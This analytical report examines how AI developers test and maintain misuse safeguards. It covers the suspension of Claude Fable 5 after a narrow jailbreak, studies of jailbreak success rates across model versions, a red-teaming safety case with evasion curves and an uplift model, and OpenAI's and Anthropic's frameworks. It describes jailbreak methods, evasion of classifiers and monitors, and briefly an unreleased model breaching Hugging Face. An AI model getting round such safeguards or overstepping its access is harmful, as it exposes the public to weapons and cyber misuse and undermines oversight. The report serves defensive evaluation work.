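Anthropic would have found the gap on the first day if it had calculated the share of traffic screened separately for each platform. The contractors produced roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, and the classifiers' log would have contained none of them. A planted harmful request would also have exposed the gap. Both checks require a complete list of the places where people can use the model, but Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had left the contractor platforms out of its scope.

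### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and suspended it three days later. The company attributed the suspension to a reported bypass of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government used export controls to order the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to selected partners.

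The government's letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later explained that the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The Amazon report does not contradict that result, because the bypass it described was narrow. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code. It argued that recalling products over such findings would stop almost all new releases across the industry.

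Anthropic had an interest in playing down the report, but outsiders could repeat its comparison with other models. If the comparison is right, the two sides disagreed mainly about severity. The hours red-teamers had spent showed how hard it was to find a universal jailbreak, but not whether a narrow one justified a recall. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks grew out of this dispute.

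The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut the number of biology requests passed to a less capable model by about 85 per cent. For the successor model, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60 per cent fewer false positives in cybersecurity, partly because users may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not develop exploits for them. Customers could therefore openly do much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to do. Anthropic has changed the safeguards several times since the thousands of hours of testing before the launch.

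### Whether newer versions resist attacks better

Studies disagree on whether newer versions of a model are generally harder to jailbreak. *JailMeter* (2026) tested 11 jailbreak methods on eight GPT and four Llama models and found that newer models usually resisted better, especially within one family. *PandaGuard* (2025) found no consistent improvement over time and reported that Qwen3 models can do worse than the older Qwen2.5. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) cites a study by Liu and colleagues in which updates of GPT, Llama and Qwen did not consistently improve robustness either. Scoring may explain part of the disagreement. *JailMeter* counts an attack as successful only if the answer contains concrete material that fulfils the request, so a model passes if it agrees to help but gives nothing useful.

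Franco's *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, compares three Claude models in detail. It tests each model on the same 7,826 harmful requests with two kinds of attack. One repeatedly revised its prompts based on the model's answers, while the other reworded each request persuasively without feedback. An open-weight model without refusal training wrote the attacks, and an attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the answer harmful.

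| Attack success rate | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasive rewording | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The combined rate tripled between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, and with 15,652 attempts against each model, chance cannot explain the increase. Changes to the test might explain part of it. Fable 5.1 was added to the study some months later, and Franco tested it with a different attacking model and a different model to guide the adaptive search. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that a score can change because the evaluation changed, not the system. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would separate the effect of the changed test from that of the changed model.

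The looser cyber safeguards don't seem to explain the increase, because both Fable models gave almost no harmful answers about exploit development or ransomware. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, where persuasive rewording succeeded on 45.6 per cent of requests. A developer that compared versions only on weapons and cyber attacks would have missed the increase.

Even harmless training can weaken a safeguard. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) examines guard models, which screen text much as Anthropic's classifiers do, after further training on a set of harmless general instructions. The attack success rate over four benchmarks rose from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent. The rise was 13 percentage points on one benchmark and only 3.2 on another, so the choice of test set affects how serious the damage looks. A routine test needs only about 290 prompts per version to have an 80 per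 cent chance of detecting a rise from 9.2 to 17.1 per cent.

The result of retraining also varies by chance. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared five models that researchers had trained in nearly the same way on the same data, and found that their harmfulness scores differed. A developer that retrains a classifier with an approved procedure therefore still has to test the new classifier. Counting refusals may not be enough, because a model can keep refusing most harmful requests while the few answers it does give become more harmful. After further training on another dataset, GPT-4o mini produced a violent threat, which the original model had not done.

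### Which check would have caught each fault

| Fault | Time in service | What could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | 8 days | A better metric |
| Claude discarding the likeliest word | About 10 to 18 days | A better metric |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | About 5 days | Human judgement |
| Narrow bypass of Fable 5 | 3 days before the suspension | Human judgement, about its severity |
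| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | At least 30 days | A check of the live set-up |
| Old instructions in Grok | 16 hours | A check of the live set-up |
| Biology classifiers off for contractors | About 11 months | A check that the safeguard was running |

Grok's posts were public and offensive, and xAI disabled the chatbot within a day. The missing classifiers didn't bother users, and the gap lasted almost a year. A few faults at three companies can't establish a rule, but the difference is probably because people complain about bad answers and have little reason to complain when a missing filter makes the model refuse them less often. Complaints helped OpenAI and Anthropic find faults that their tests had missed, but developers can't expect the same help with safeguards, so they have to check that these are running on every platform.

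A problem that people first find through judgement can sometimes be measured routinely afterwards. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in April 2025, but once people had identified the problem, its engineers could write one and run it before every later release. The dispute over Fable 5 is harder to quantify. Anthropic could easily measure how often its new classifier blocked the Amazon technique, but people still had to decide how much harm the technique could do.

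## A safety case that keeps red-teaming running after release

When AISI reports that an expert needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, the developer still has to decide whether six hours is enough. Clymer and colleagues propose a way to decide, using their hypothetical developer that patches its safeguards every day. This developer converts the attacker's time into expected harm and compares the result with a limit it set in advance. It also keeps red-teaming for as long as the assistant is on sale, because someone may find a new jailbreak at any time.

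They present the method as a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and that carmakers and healthcare providers have since adopted them.

The developer claims that the assistant, with its safeguards, will not add more than a fixed amount to the expected harm from one kind of misuse. The developer can state this limit in deaths or dollars per year. Companies often describe risk levels in words such as "high", so they would need to attach numbers to those words. The developer then argues that the assistant can raise the risk only by helping novices along one route to harm, that safeguards and repairs keep the added risk below the limit, and that the developer will keep the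 safeguards in place. Red-teaming provides most of the evidence that the added risk is below the limit.

### From harmful requests to evasion curves

Experts on the threat write a list of harmful requests that covers every stage of the route, in roughly the proportions an attacker would need. Some requests may be too dangerous to show to testers. The developer can replace these with safer ones if it trains its safeguards to refuse the substitutes just as thoroughly. The engineers who build the safeguards never see the list, because they might tune the safeguards to it.

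The red team consists of contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, and members of the public in a bounty programme. Contractors earn a flat wage plus a bonus that grows with the risk they demonstrate, and the developer drops those who fall far behind the others. Contractors should not own shares in the company, since shareholders gain when the model passes. Bounty hunters earn money only for requests they get the model to answer.

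Testers may reword requests, split them up or skip to the easiest ones on the list. They can use anything a novice could use, including other AI models, social media and money to buy jailbreaks on black markets. A real attacker has less freedom, because a weapons project needs particular answers in a particular order. The testers' extra freedom should make the safeguards look weaker than they are, which is a safer error than making them look stronger.

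Testers learn the score of each answer they submit and can try again, up to once every five minutes. A real attacker who acts on a wrong answer may lose days. Penalising wrong submissions would be more realistic, but it works only with testers who don't already know the answers, and in a programme that runs for months, testers eventually see the same requests again. The most cautious option is to give every tester the answers in advance and forbid them from having the assistant simply repeat those answers.

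Each tester's work produces an evasion curve, with time penalties for bans. The test must also account for patching. On the live service, a novice who finds a universal jailbreak can use it only until the next daily update, and can put only a few answers to use in that time. A tester with the same jailbreak could work through the whole list of requests in an afternoon. The developer therefore patches the test system every 24 hours or as soon as a tester has three requests answered, whichever comes first. The limit is three because Clymer and colleagues assume a novice could use that many answers in a day.

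If testers rarely find jailbreaks, the developer has few repairs to study. It can learn more from each jailbreak by making several variations and giving each one to a different tester. It then sees how far each tester gets before it patches the vulnerability, which gives a steadier estimate than a single tester's result.

Finally, the developer combines the curves and extends them beyond the tested period, because a determined novice may keep going longer than any contractor. Clymer and colleagues prescribe no formula for this step. One possible tool is survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), a study of AI agents that help with illicit tasks, applies it to red-teaming by treating the process as a wait for the first jailbreak under a limited budget. In survival analysis, a tester who gives up after 100 hours still provides evidence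 that the search takes longer than that.

### The uplift model

The evasion curves measure delay. To convert delay into harm, Clymer and colleagues use what they call an uplift model, which estimates how much risk the assistant adds to the risk that already exists. It uses these quantities:

- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year. An attempt is a project on which a novice spends more than two weeks.
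- *D* is the expected damage from each successful attempt.
- *t* is the time that a novice invests in an attempt, and *f*(*t*) is the probability density of that time across novices. It describes how long people are willing to keep going.
- *p*(*t*) is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the novice invests time *t*. There are three versions: *p*_none without the assistant, *p*_pre with the assistant but no safeguards, and *p*_post with both.
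- *Q* is the number of harmful requests per day that a novice would make if there were no safeguards.
- *r* is the number of requests answered so far, and *E*(*r*) is the total time a novice must spend on evading safeguards to get that many answers.

The risk in each situation is attempts times damage times the average chance of success:

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*, with the integral running from zero to infinity.

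The uplift is the difference between the risk with the protected assistant and the risk without any assistant:

*U* = *R*_post − *R*_none.

Threat experts estimate *a*, *D*, *f* and *p*_none. Tests of the model's dangerous capabilities help them estimate *p*_pre and *Q*. Nobody can observe *p*_post directly, so the model derives it from the evasion curves:

*p*_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*_pre(*r*/*Q*).

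Without safeguards, a novice needs *r*/*Q* days to get *r* answers. With safeguards, the same answers take *E*(*r*) days longer and give the same chance of success. In a graph of success against time, the safeguards move every point on the curve to the right.

The printed equation for *R*_none contains *p*_pre, but this must be a misprint for *p*_none, given the definitions. With *p*_pre, the uplift would be negative for any safeguard that slowed attackers down, which would mean that releasing the assistant made the world safer.

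### An invented example

Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and asks for five a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. Evading the safeguards adds ten days. Everyone who makes an attempt spends at least 14 days on it, and the time beyond that follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days. The share of novices who last 20 days is e^(−6/20), or 74 per cent, and the share who last 30 days is e^(−16/20), or 45 per cent.

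To convert these shares into an amount of harm, suppose also that there are 20 attempts a year, that one in ten novices who finish the project succeeds, and that each success causes $100 million of damage. Without any assistant, the same project takes 60 days and 10 per cent of novices last that long, so the existing risk is 20 × 0.1 × 0.1 × $100 million, or about $20 million a year. The risk is $148 million a year with the unprotected assistant and $90 million with ten days of evasion.

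| Days spent on evasion | Total days needed | Share of novices who last | Harm added by the assistant, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 74% | $128 million |
| 10 | 30 | 45% | $70 million |
| 20 | 40 | 27% | $34 million |
| 30 | 50 | 17% | $13 million |
| 40 | 60 | 10% | $0 |

Safeguards that lengthen the project by half remove a little less than half of the added harm. If the developer's limit on added harm is $5 million a year, it needs safeguards that delay a novice by about 36 days.

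The last row doesn't depend on the guesses about attempts and damage. The assistant saves a novice 40 days, so using it is pointless once evasion takes 40 days. Clymer and colleagues likewise say that experts can judge very long or very short evasion times without a model. Between the extremes, the guesses matter more. If each success caused $10 million of damage, 15 days of evasion would be enough to meet the same limit, but at $1 billion the developer would need almost 40.

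The example also shows why a universal jailbreak weakens the argument so much. In AISI's timed comparison, its expert took seven hours to find one for the better-defended system. If that jailbreak kept working, a novice as skilled as the expert would lose less than a day, and the share of novices who last would fall only from 74 to 71 per cent. If patching stopped each jailbreak after a day, the novice would need 20 of them. At seven hours each, they would add 17.5 eight-hour days, and the share would fall to 31 per cent. Real novices would need longer to find the first jailbreak, but perhaps much less time for the next 19, since a small variation may get past the patch.

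The model relies on six assumptions. The first three are that no attempt shorter than two weeks succeeds, that a fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly, and that attempts are independent. The fourth is that the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. The last two are that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and that they gain nothing from exceeding a fixed number of requests per day. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of these assumptions are false, but they believe that developers can make all of them err on the side of caution.

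The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is hard to accept, because an assistant that shortens a project from 60 days to 20 may tempt people who would otherwise never have started. The assumption that attempts are independent is also doubtful, because a jailbreak posted online makes every later attempt easier.

### Three policies for release and afterwards

The developer commits to three policies. First, it tests the assistant before release and releases it only if the estimated risk is below the limit. Second, it continues the tests while the assistant is on sale. In these tests, the red team has months to search for jailbreaks and can collect them from the internet. Third, if test results indicate that the risk will exceed the limit, the developer corrects the problem within one month by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restricting access.

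Clymer and colleagues call the month arbitrary. Whether it is short enough depends on how quickly attackers can use a jailbreak, so the researchers simulated a sudden collapse of the safeguards. Novices in the simulation start attempts at random times. At a chosen moment a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Each novice continues at the faster pace from the point on the unprotected curve that matches their progress. In the invented example, somebody 15 days into a 30-day project would have 50 answers and need 10 more days instead of 15.

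In many simulation runs with example settings, the annual rate of harm rose, crossed the limit three months after the jailbreak appeared, and later levelled off. A developer that corrects the problem within one month of noticing it would therefore have two months to notice it. The paper's pseudo-code seems to count a novice's earlier progress twice. If the program behind the published curve did the same, the actual risk would rise more slowly than the curve shows.

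The three-month figure depends on the simulation's settings, though. In the invented example, an unprotected project takes 20 days, so risk would settle at its new level 20 days after the jailbreak appeared, and a month would be too long. The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak doesn't change how many people make attempts, but a widely reported one probably would.

The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how the last resort, withdrawing a model, works. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that the US government issued its order after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access. Access returned on 1 July, according to Bove's (2026) Fortune article, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. A company can evidently withdraw a model within days, and Anthropic had a new classifier ready in less than a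 month.

But nobody published an estimate of the harm that the jailbreak added, and CNAS describes its severity as contested. The uplift model would at least have focused the dispute. In its terms, Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do the same things means that the jailbreak saved an attacker almost no time. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes the company as saying that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is not yet possible, so it tries to make them narrow or "very expensive to produce". Both raise *E*(*r*), because an expensive jailbreak takes more effort to find and an attacker with a narrow one soon has to look for another.

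### The case for continuous testing

A developer that tests periodically has to extrapolate how the evasion curves change between tests. Clymer and colleagues think this extrapolation is so difficult that continuous testing is generally the right approach. A developer that still tests periodically should extrapolate more cautiously, which may mean stricter safeguards and more false refusals.

They also expect safeguards to weaken after release because far more people can attack them. Most of these people have no plans to build a weapon, but they may publish what they find. A developer that tests only before release stops looking for weaknesses when the number of people who might find them grows.

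The simulation gives a rough idea of how often periodic tests would be needed. Suppose a jailbreak appears at a random time, every test finds it at once, and the developer has two months to notice it. A yearly test would then catch it in time one time in six, and a half-yearly test one time in three. Only tests at most two months apart would always catch it in time. Real tests also take weeks and may miss the jailbreak. Someone who watches online forums every day could spot a published jailbreak much sooner and with little effort, but would not see one that its finder kept private.

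A developer that tests continuously still has to forecast risk. The safety case requires it to bound the risk one month ahead, because repairs may take that long. A one-month forecast is easier to defend than a forecast of six or 12 months.

### Bounties as a continuous test

Clymer and colleagues suggest that continuous testing could be run as a bug bounty, as long as its rules match those of their evaluation. Existing programmes fall short of this. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper want bounties to run all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of opening for a month or two with a narrow target. They also note that developers grade the severity of each report themselves and look better if the grade is low. In the safety case, a low grade would flatten the evasion curve and reduce the estimated risk.

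Confidentiality rules may also keep the best people away. Gleave and Barton-Cooper quote one potential participant in OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5.5 who thought a non-disclosure agreement was "a lot to ask". After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a programme in which security researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for review. It doesn't require a non-disclosure agreement, but it also doesn't pay, whereas Clymer and colleagues rely on large payments to keep testers motivated.

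Even a generous bounty may not produce an evasion curve, because the developer seldom knows how long participants worked. Anthropic could only roughly estimate the hours spent on its invitation-only bounty. A report from a stranger is an excellent warning of a weakness, but to measure how much effort evasion takes, the developer also needs to know how many hours that person spent and how many hours everyone else spent finding nothing. Paying some participants to record their hours would help.

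### Uncertain numbers

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They believe an uncertain model is generally better than none, but advise caution when the conclusion depends on the model's details. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise presents its safety case as one possible path that developers will have to adapt to their own threats and risk limits.

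Cautious estimates are the obvious remedy, but their safety margins multiply. A developer that doubles its estimates of the number of attempts, the damage and the chance of success ends up with a risk estimate eight times as high. Clymer and colleagues worry that tests this cautious would "cry wolf" and burden companies for no reason. They leave the design of reliable but less cautious tests to later work.

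*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the organisation SaferAI, presents a more detailed alternative. The method divides an attack into steps, and experts give a range of values for each step instead of a single number. A program then draws values from these ranges thousands of times to show how uncertain the total is. In the invented example, this would replace "$70 million" with a spread of outcomes, and a developer could require a 95 per cent chance of staying below its limit.

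Murray and colleagues note that risk models are hard to check because there are few records of harm traceable to AI. Biological weapons are a partial exception, because the absence of recent attacks limits how high the existing risk can be. Developers could run experiments to estimate *p*_pre and *p*_none. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in a position paper that safety research should measure how much more harm people can do with a frontier model than with conventional tools. The gap between the two curves is this quantity for one kind of attack.

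Murray and colleagues also discuss how, when a safety case attaches probabilities to claims, a developer has to be extremely confident of every supporting claim to be highly confident of the overall one. If a case depends on ten independent claims and each is 95 per cent certain, the chance that all are true is only about 60 per cent. Each claim would have to be 99.5 per cent certain for the chance to reach 95 per cent. The claims may also not be independent. For example, a red team that misses a whole family of attacks would undermine both the evasion curves and the evidence that patching works.

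Much of the evidence in the example is "expert assessment", and the developer chooses the experts. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases* raises the concern that people who set out to argue for safety may reason towards the answer they want. Clymer replies there that he expects most of the value to come from clearer thinking among researchers. Clearer thinking is a good reason to write a safety case, but a weaker reason for an outsider to trust its final number.

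### Harms that need few answers or little time

The argument works best for a project that takes weeks and needs many answers. An attacker who needs only three answers may, with luck, get them in an afternoon, before bans or daily patches can help. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their case is hard to justify for harms that require so few answers. They leave open the problem of harms that happen too fast for the developer to respond.

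The argument is weaker for cyber attacks than for biological ones. A biological weapon needs laboratory work, which no jailbreak can shorten to an hour. But some of AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 let the model carry out long hacking tasks. When the model does the work, there is little left for *t* to measure, and the two-week minimum excludes the fastest attackers from the calculation.

There are also many ways to cause harm with software, so no list of requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or especially close to legitimate work. If testers cannot get help even with those, they probably cannot get help with the rest. The developer would have to support this inference with evidence or expert judgement. Security companies would notice the false refusals, because they ask about the tasks closest to legitimate work every day.

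### Testers and real attackers

One claim in the safety case is that red-teamers are, on average, more skilled than individual novices. This is easy to believe if the developer pays well and hires carefully. The public as a whole may still find a jailbreak first. Suppose ten red-teamers each find a jailbreak every three months on average, and 1,000 hobbyists each find one every 100 months. Together, the red-teamers find about three a month and the hobbyists ten, so there is about a three in four chance that a hobbyist finds the next one. This is why the developer lets its red-teamers search forums and black markets for jailbreaks that others have found.

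The uplift model counts only time, so money complicates the comparison. A novice's budget of almost $30,000 is about twice FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so even that favourable result does not rule out a novice being able to afford one. The novice would also need FAR.AI's toolkit, or a seller who had something similar.

Attackers whom one model refuses could also look for another that helps, as *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the full report on FAR.AI's tests, warns. In the uplift model, a poorly protected rival raises the existing risk. If a rival already let novices finish in 20 days, the protected assistant in the example would add nothing, however weak its own safeguards were. Several careless companies could then each point to the others and truthfully report a small uplift, while the total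 risk stayed high. A regulator would therefore need to estimate the risk from all of them together.

An argument restricted to novices doesn't cover skilled groups. A state laboratory or a criminal gang may have better attackers than the red team does, and may spend more time than any novice would. The developer needs a different argument for these groups, for example that the assistant would teach them little they don't already know.

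### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that research on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates too much on the decision to release a finished system. They write that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because test flights didn't crash. Their examples come mostly from other papers, including a 2024 paper led by Clymer on safety cases in general. They fear that such safety cases could become "paper safety", documents that confirm a decision somebody has already made.

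The misuse case answers part of this objection, since testing continues after release and can force the developer to withdraw the assistant. But it assumes that the model has dangerous knowledge. Clymer and colleagues mention that developers could remove harmful material from the training data or train a model to forget it, but they note doubts about whether either works well and include neither in their argument. A full engineering case would also address why the developer had not removed the hazard before filtering the answers.

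British safety regulation also works differently from a fixed limit. As *Clear, Compelling Arguments* explains, it calls for risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible keeps reducing it until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. A developer with a fixed limit of $5 million could stop at $4.9 million, even if another week's work would halve the risk. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to respond to new jailbreaks as fast as they can even when the risk is below the limit, though the safety case doesn't require this. They also recommend practising the response before release.

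### Models that change before the curves are complete

Clymer and colleagues want red-teamers to be able to search for months, but developers may not keep a model on sale that long. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra in less than five months. Five full-time testers would do about 2,000 hours of testing in ten weeks. If they found no universal jailbreak, the 95 per cent upper bound on the discovery rate would be about one per 670 hours, but the model might have few users left by then.

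Under the developer's first policy, each new model would need new tests before its release. The request list, the number of attempts, the damage and the test of account bans would carry over because they don't depend on the model. The evasion curves are the most expensive input and the least likely to carry over.

Developers can't safely assume that a new version of a model is at least as robust as the old one. Timm and colleagues' expert-guided search found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the four other domains it found a similar or greater number on Grok 4.5. After the update, a developer could have relaxed about a safety case for biology but would have had more work to do on one for cyber attacks.

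A cautious developer could start by assuming that a new model's safeguards take no more effort to evade than the weakest it had measured on any recent version, and raise that estimate only as testers accumulated hours on the new model. In the invented example, suppose that the safeguards on earlier versions took attackers 20, 30 and 40 days to evade. The new model would start at 20 days, with an estimated $34 million of added harm a year. Under a limit of $5 million, the developer could not release it for sale until testers had shown that its safeguards were stronger. This rule would delay releases, which would be expensive for a company whose competitors do not wait.

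## How developers' safety frameworks divide the work

Clymer and colleagues' safety case describes a hypothetical developer that promises to keep testing after release. Real developers make their promises in frontier safety frameworks, documents in which a company explains how it will test its models for severe risks and what safeguards it will apply. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

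All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployed models, but METR found timelines for evaluations in only nine. It found none in those of xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA. The evaluations mostly measure capabilities, meaning what a model could do for an attacker without safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic are much less exact about when they will test whether their safeguards still work.

### OpenAI's scalable evaluations and deep dives

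OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates quick tests from deep ones. It covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area a model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of threat. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

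The quick tests, called scalable evaluations, are automated. Each has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chooses in advance as a sign that a model may have reached High or Critical. Before release, OpenAI runs them on every model the framework covers. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up. Deep dives are slower and are meant to check what the scalable evaluations found. They include red-teaming by experts, laboratory studies and evaluations by outside organisations.

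The results of the scalable evaluations go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. If the scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the group may decide that no further action is necessary. It may also decide that the model has crossed a threshold and needs safeguards. If the evidence is unclear, it may ask for a deep dive, which the scores alone do not trigger. OpenAI also describes deep dives as periodic checks on the scalable evaluations, but does not say how often they happen. If the two kinds of evaluation disagree, the group weighs all the evidence.

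This has the same weakness as reviewing only the messages that a classifier flags. If the group orders deep dives mainly when scores are high or unclear, it will find false alarms but not dangerous models that passed. To find those, OpenAI would have to run deep dives on some models that passed easily.

GPT-6 Astra went through something like this sequence in 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached that level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes the same caution as a general practice. OpenAI has sometimes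 treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out.

### What a Safeguards Report must contain

The pairing of scalable evaluations and deep dives applies only to capabilities. For safeguards, OpenAI has a separate document called the Safeguards Report.

Before 2025, OpenAI planned to check its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards in place. It now calls this approach flawed. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from a project that rates AI companies on safety, explains that safeguards usually work when someone asks the question directly, but users can get around them with a jailbreak.

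A Safeguards Report should identify the ways severe harm could occur and match each one to particular safeguards. It should also cover how well those safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations of the evidence. OpenAI commits to choosing a measure of efficacy and a threshold for each safeguard. Its framework gives examples of the measures but not of the thresholds.

The examples depend on what OpenAI is claiming.

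- If the claim is that users cannot get harmful help, OpenAI might use automated and expert red-teaming, measured as success for a given amount of resources, which is close to evasion cost. It might also use bounty results, jailbreak benchmarks and the number of jailbreaks found in earlier deployments.
- If the claim is that monitors will catch misuse in time, it might measure their precision and recall, how fast reviewers act, the time to patch a known jailbreak, and how many accounts red-teamers can open without detection.
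- If the claim is that only trustworthy people have access, it might release the model to gradually wider groups and watch for abuse.

OpenAI calls these examples illustrative, so a report could leave out the expert red-teaming and still follow the framework. AI Lab Watch doubts that the number of jailbreaks in earlier deployments is much evidence that a sophisticated team couldn't repeatedly jailbreak the new model. This doubt seems right for any harm that a single team could cause. Past counts are more useful when the harm would be severe only if many separate attackers succeeded.

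OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reads the report and can recommend release, ask for more evaluation, or find the safeguards inadequate. The company's leadership makes the final decision and can act without the group, though the board can reverse that decision. Outside organisations test the safeguards if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and good testers are available.

OpenAI announced this version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promising stronger requirements for what it means to "sufficiently minimize" risk. AI Lab Watch replied that it was "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The release of GPT-5.6 partly clarifies this. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing, so OpenAI evidently does not require that experts fail to find one. Its confidence must have rested on monitoring, bans and rapid repairs.

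### When OpenAI has to look again

The framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already addresses the associated risks. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability, and major changes in how customers can use a model, such as letting them train it further. Because it can reuse safeguards, OpenAI expects most deployments to need few new ones and little additional stress-testing.

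Reuse saves a lot of work, but it is risky because safeguards can hold up differently on a new model, as Timm and colleagues' results for two versions of Grok suggest. OpenAI's examples do not include an update that weakens a safeguard without changing capabilities. For such cases, it has a more general rule that it will review whether safeguards are sufficient if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected, but someone has to produce that evidence first. When Anthropic's biology classifiers were off on its contractor platforms, the log that would have provided such evidence was also off.

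Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI may run what it calls light-touch evaluations when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. Every six months, it decides whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed since the last update, if a more capable model will come out within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

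The first exemption suits capabilities better than safeguards, because attackers may learn a lot in six months about a model that has not changed. OpenAI would still have to act if it had reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk had been materially undermined, and a widely shared universal jailbreak could give it such grounds. But the six-month interval may matter little when models are replaced so quickly. A review six months after the launch of GPT-5.5 would have examined a model that already had two successors.

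OpenAI's less conspicuous commitment to document why it accepts a model's remaining risk may be more useful. The documentation includes foreseeable conditions under which those reasons might no longer hold. One such condition could be that a universal jailbreak stays available for more than a week, or that the monitor's recall on planted requests falls below 90 per cent. Programs and staff could check for these conditions every day, and OpenAI could bring the red team back if one occurred.

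### The rewrite announced in August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, after its first assessment of Astra and after another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that much of the document dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined in it. OpenAI said it was strengthening monitoring throughout development, adding security and alignment safeguards earlier, and applying stricter safeguards when it scaled up the later stages of training. The new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs, according to Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

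These changes mainly address what a model might do while OpenAI is developing it. They do not alter the division between scalable evaluations and deep dives, or the contents of a Safeguards Report. The new text had not replaced the old one by 1 September, when OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and still linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version.

In that version, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It also committed to halting further development of such a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The 1 September post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, and the release began two days later. OpenAI may have settled those requirements internally well before then, but outsiders had very little time to compare the standard with the evidence. A later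 OpenAI post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, groups the company's protections by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse once customers have access.

### Anthropic's system cards and Risk Reports

Anthropic divides the work between two kinds of report. A system card accompanies each major new model, and a Risk Report periodically assesses the company's models and safeguards together. Version 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose latest edition, 3.4, took effect on 8 July, requires the Risk Reports. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* gives the interval between Risk Reports as three to six months.

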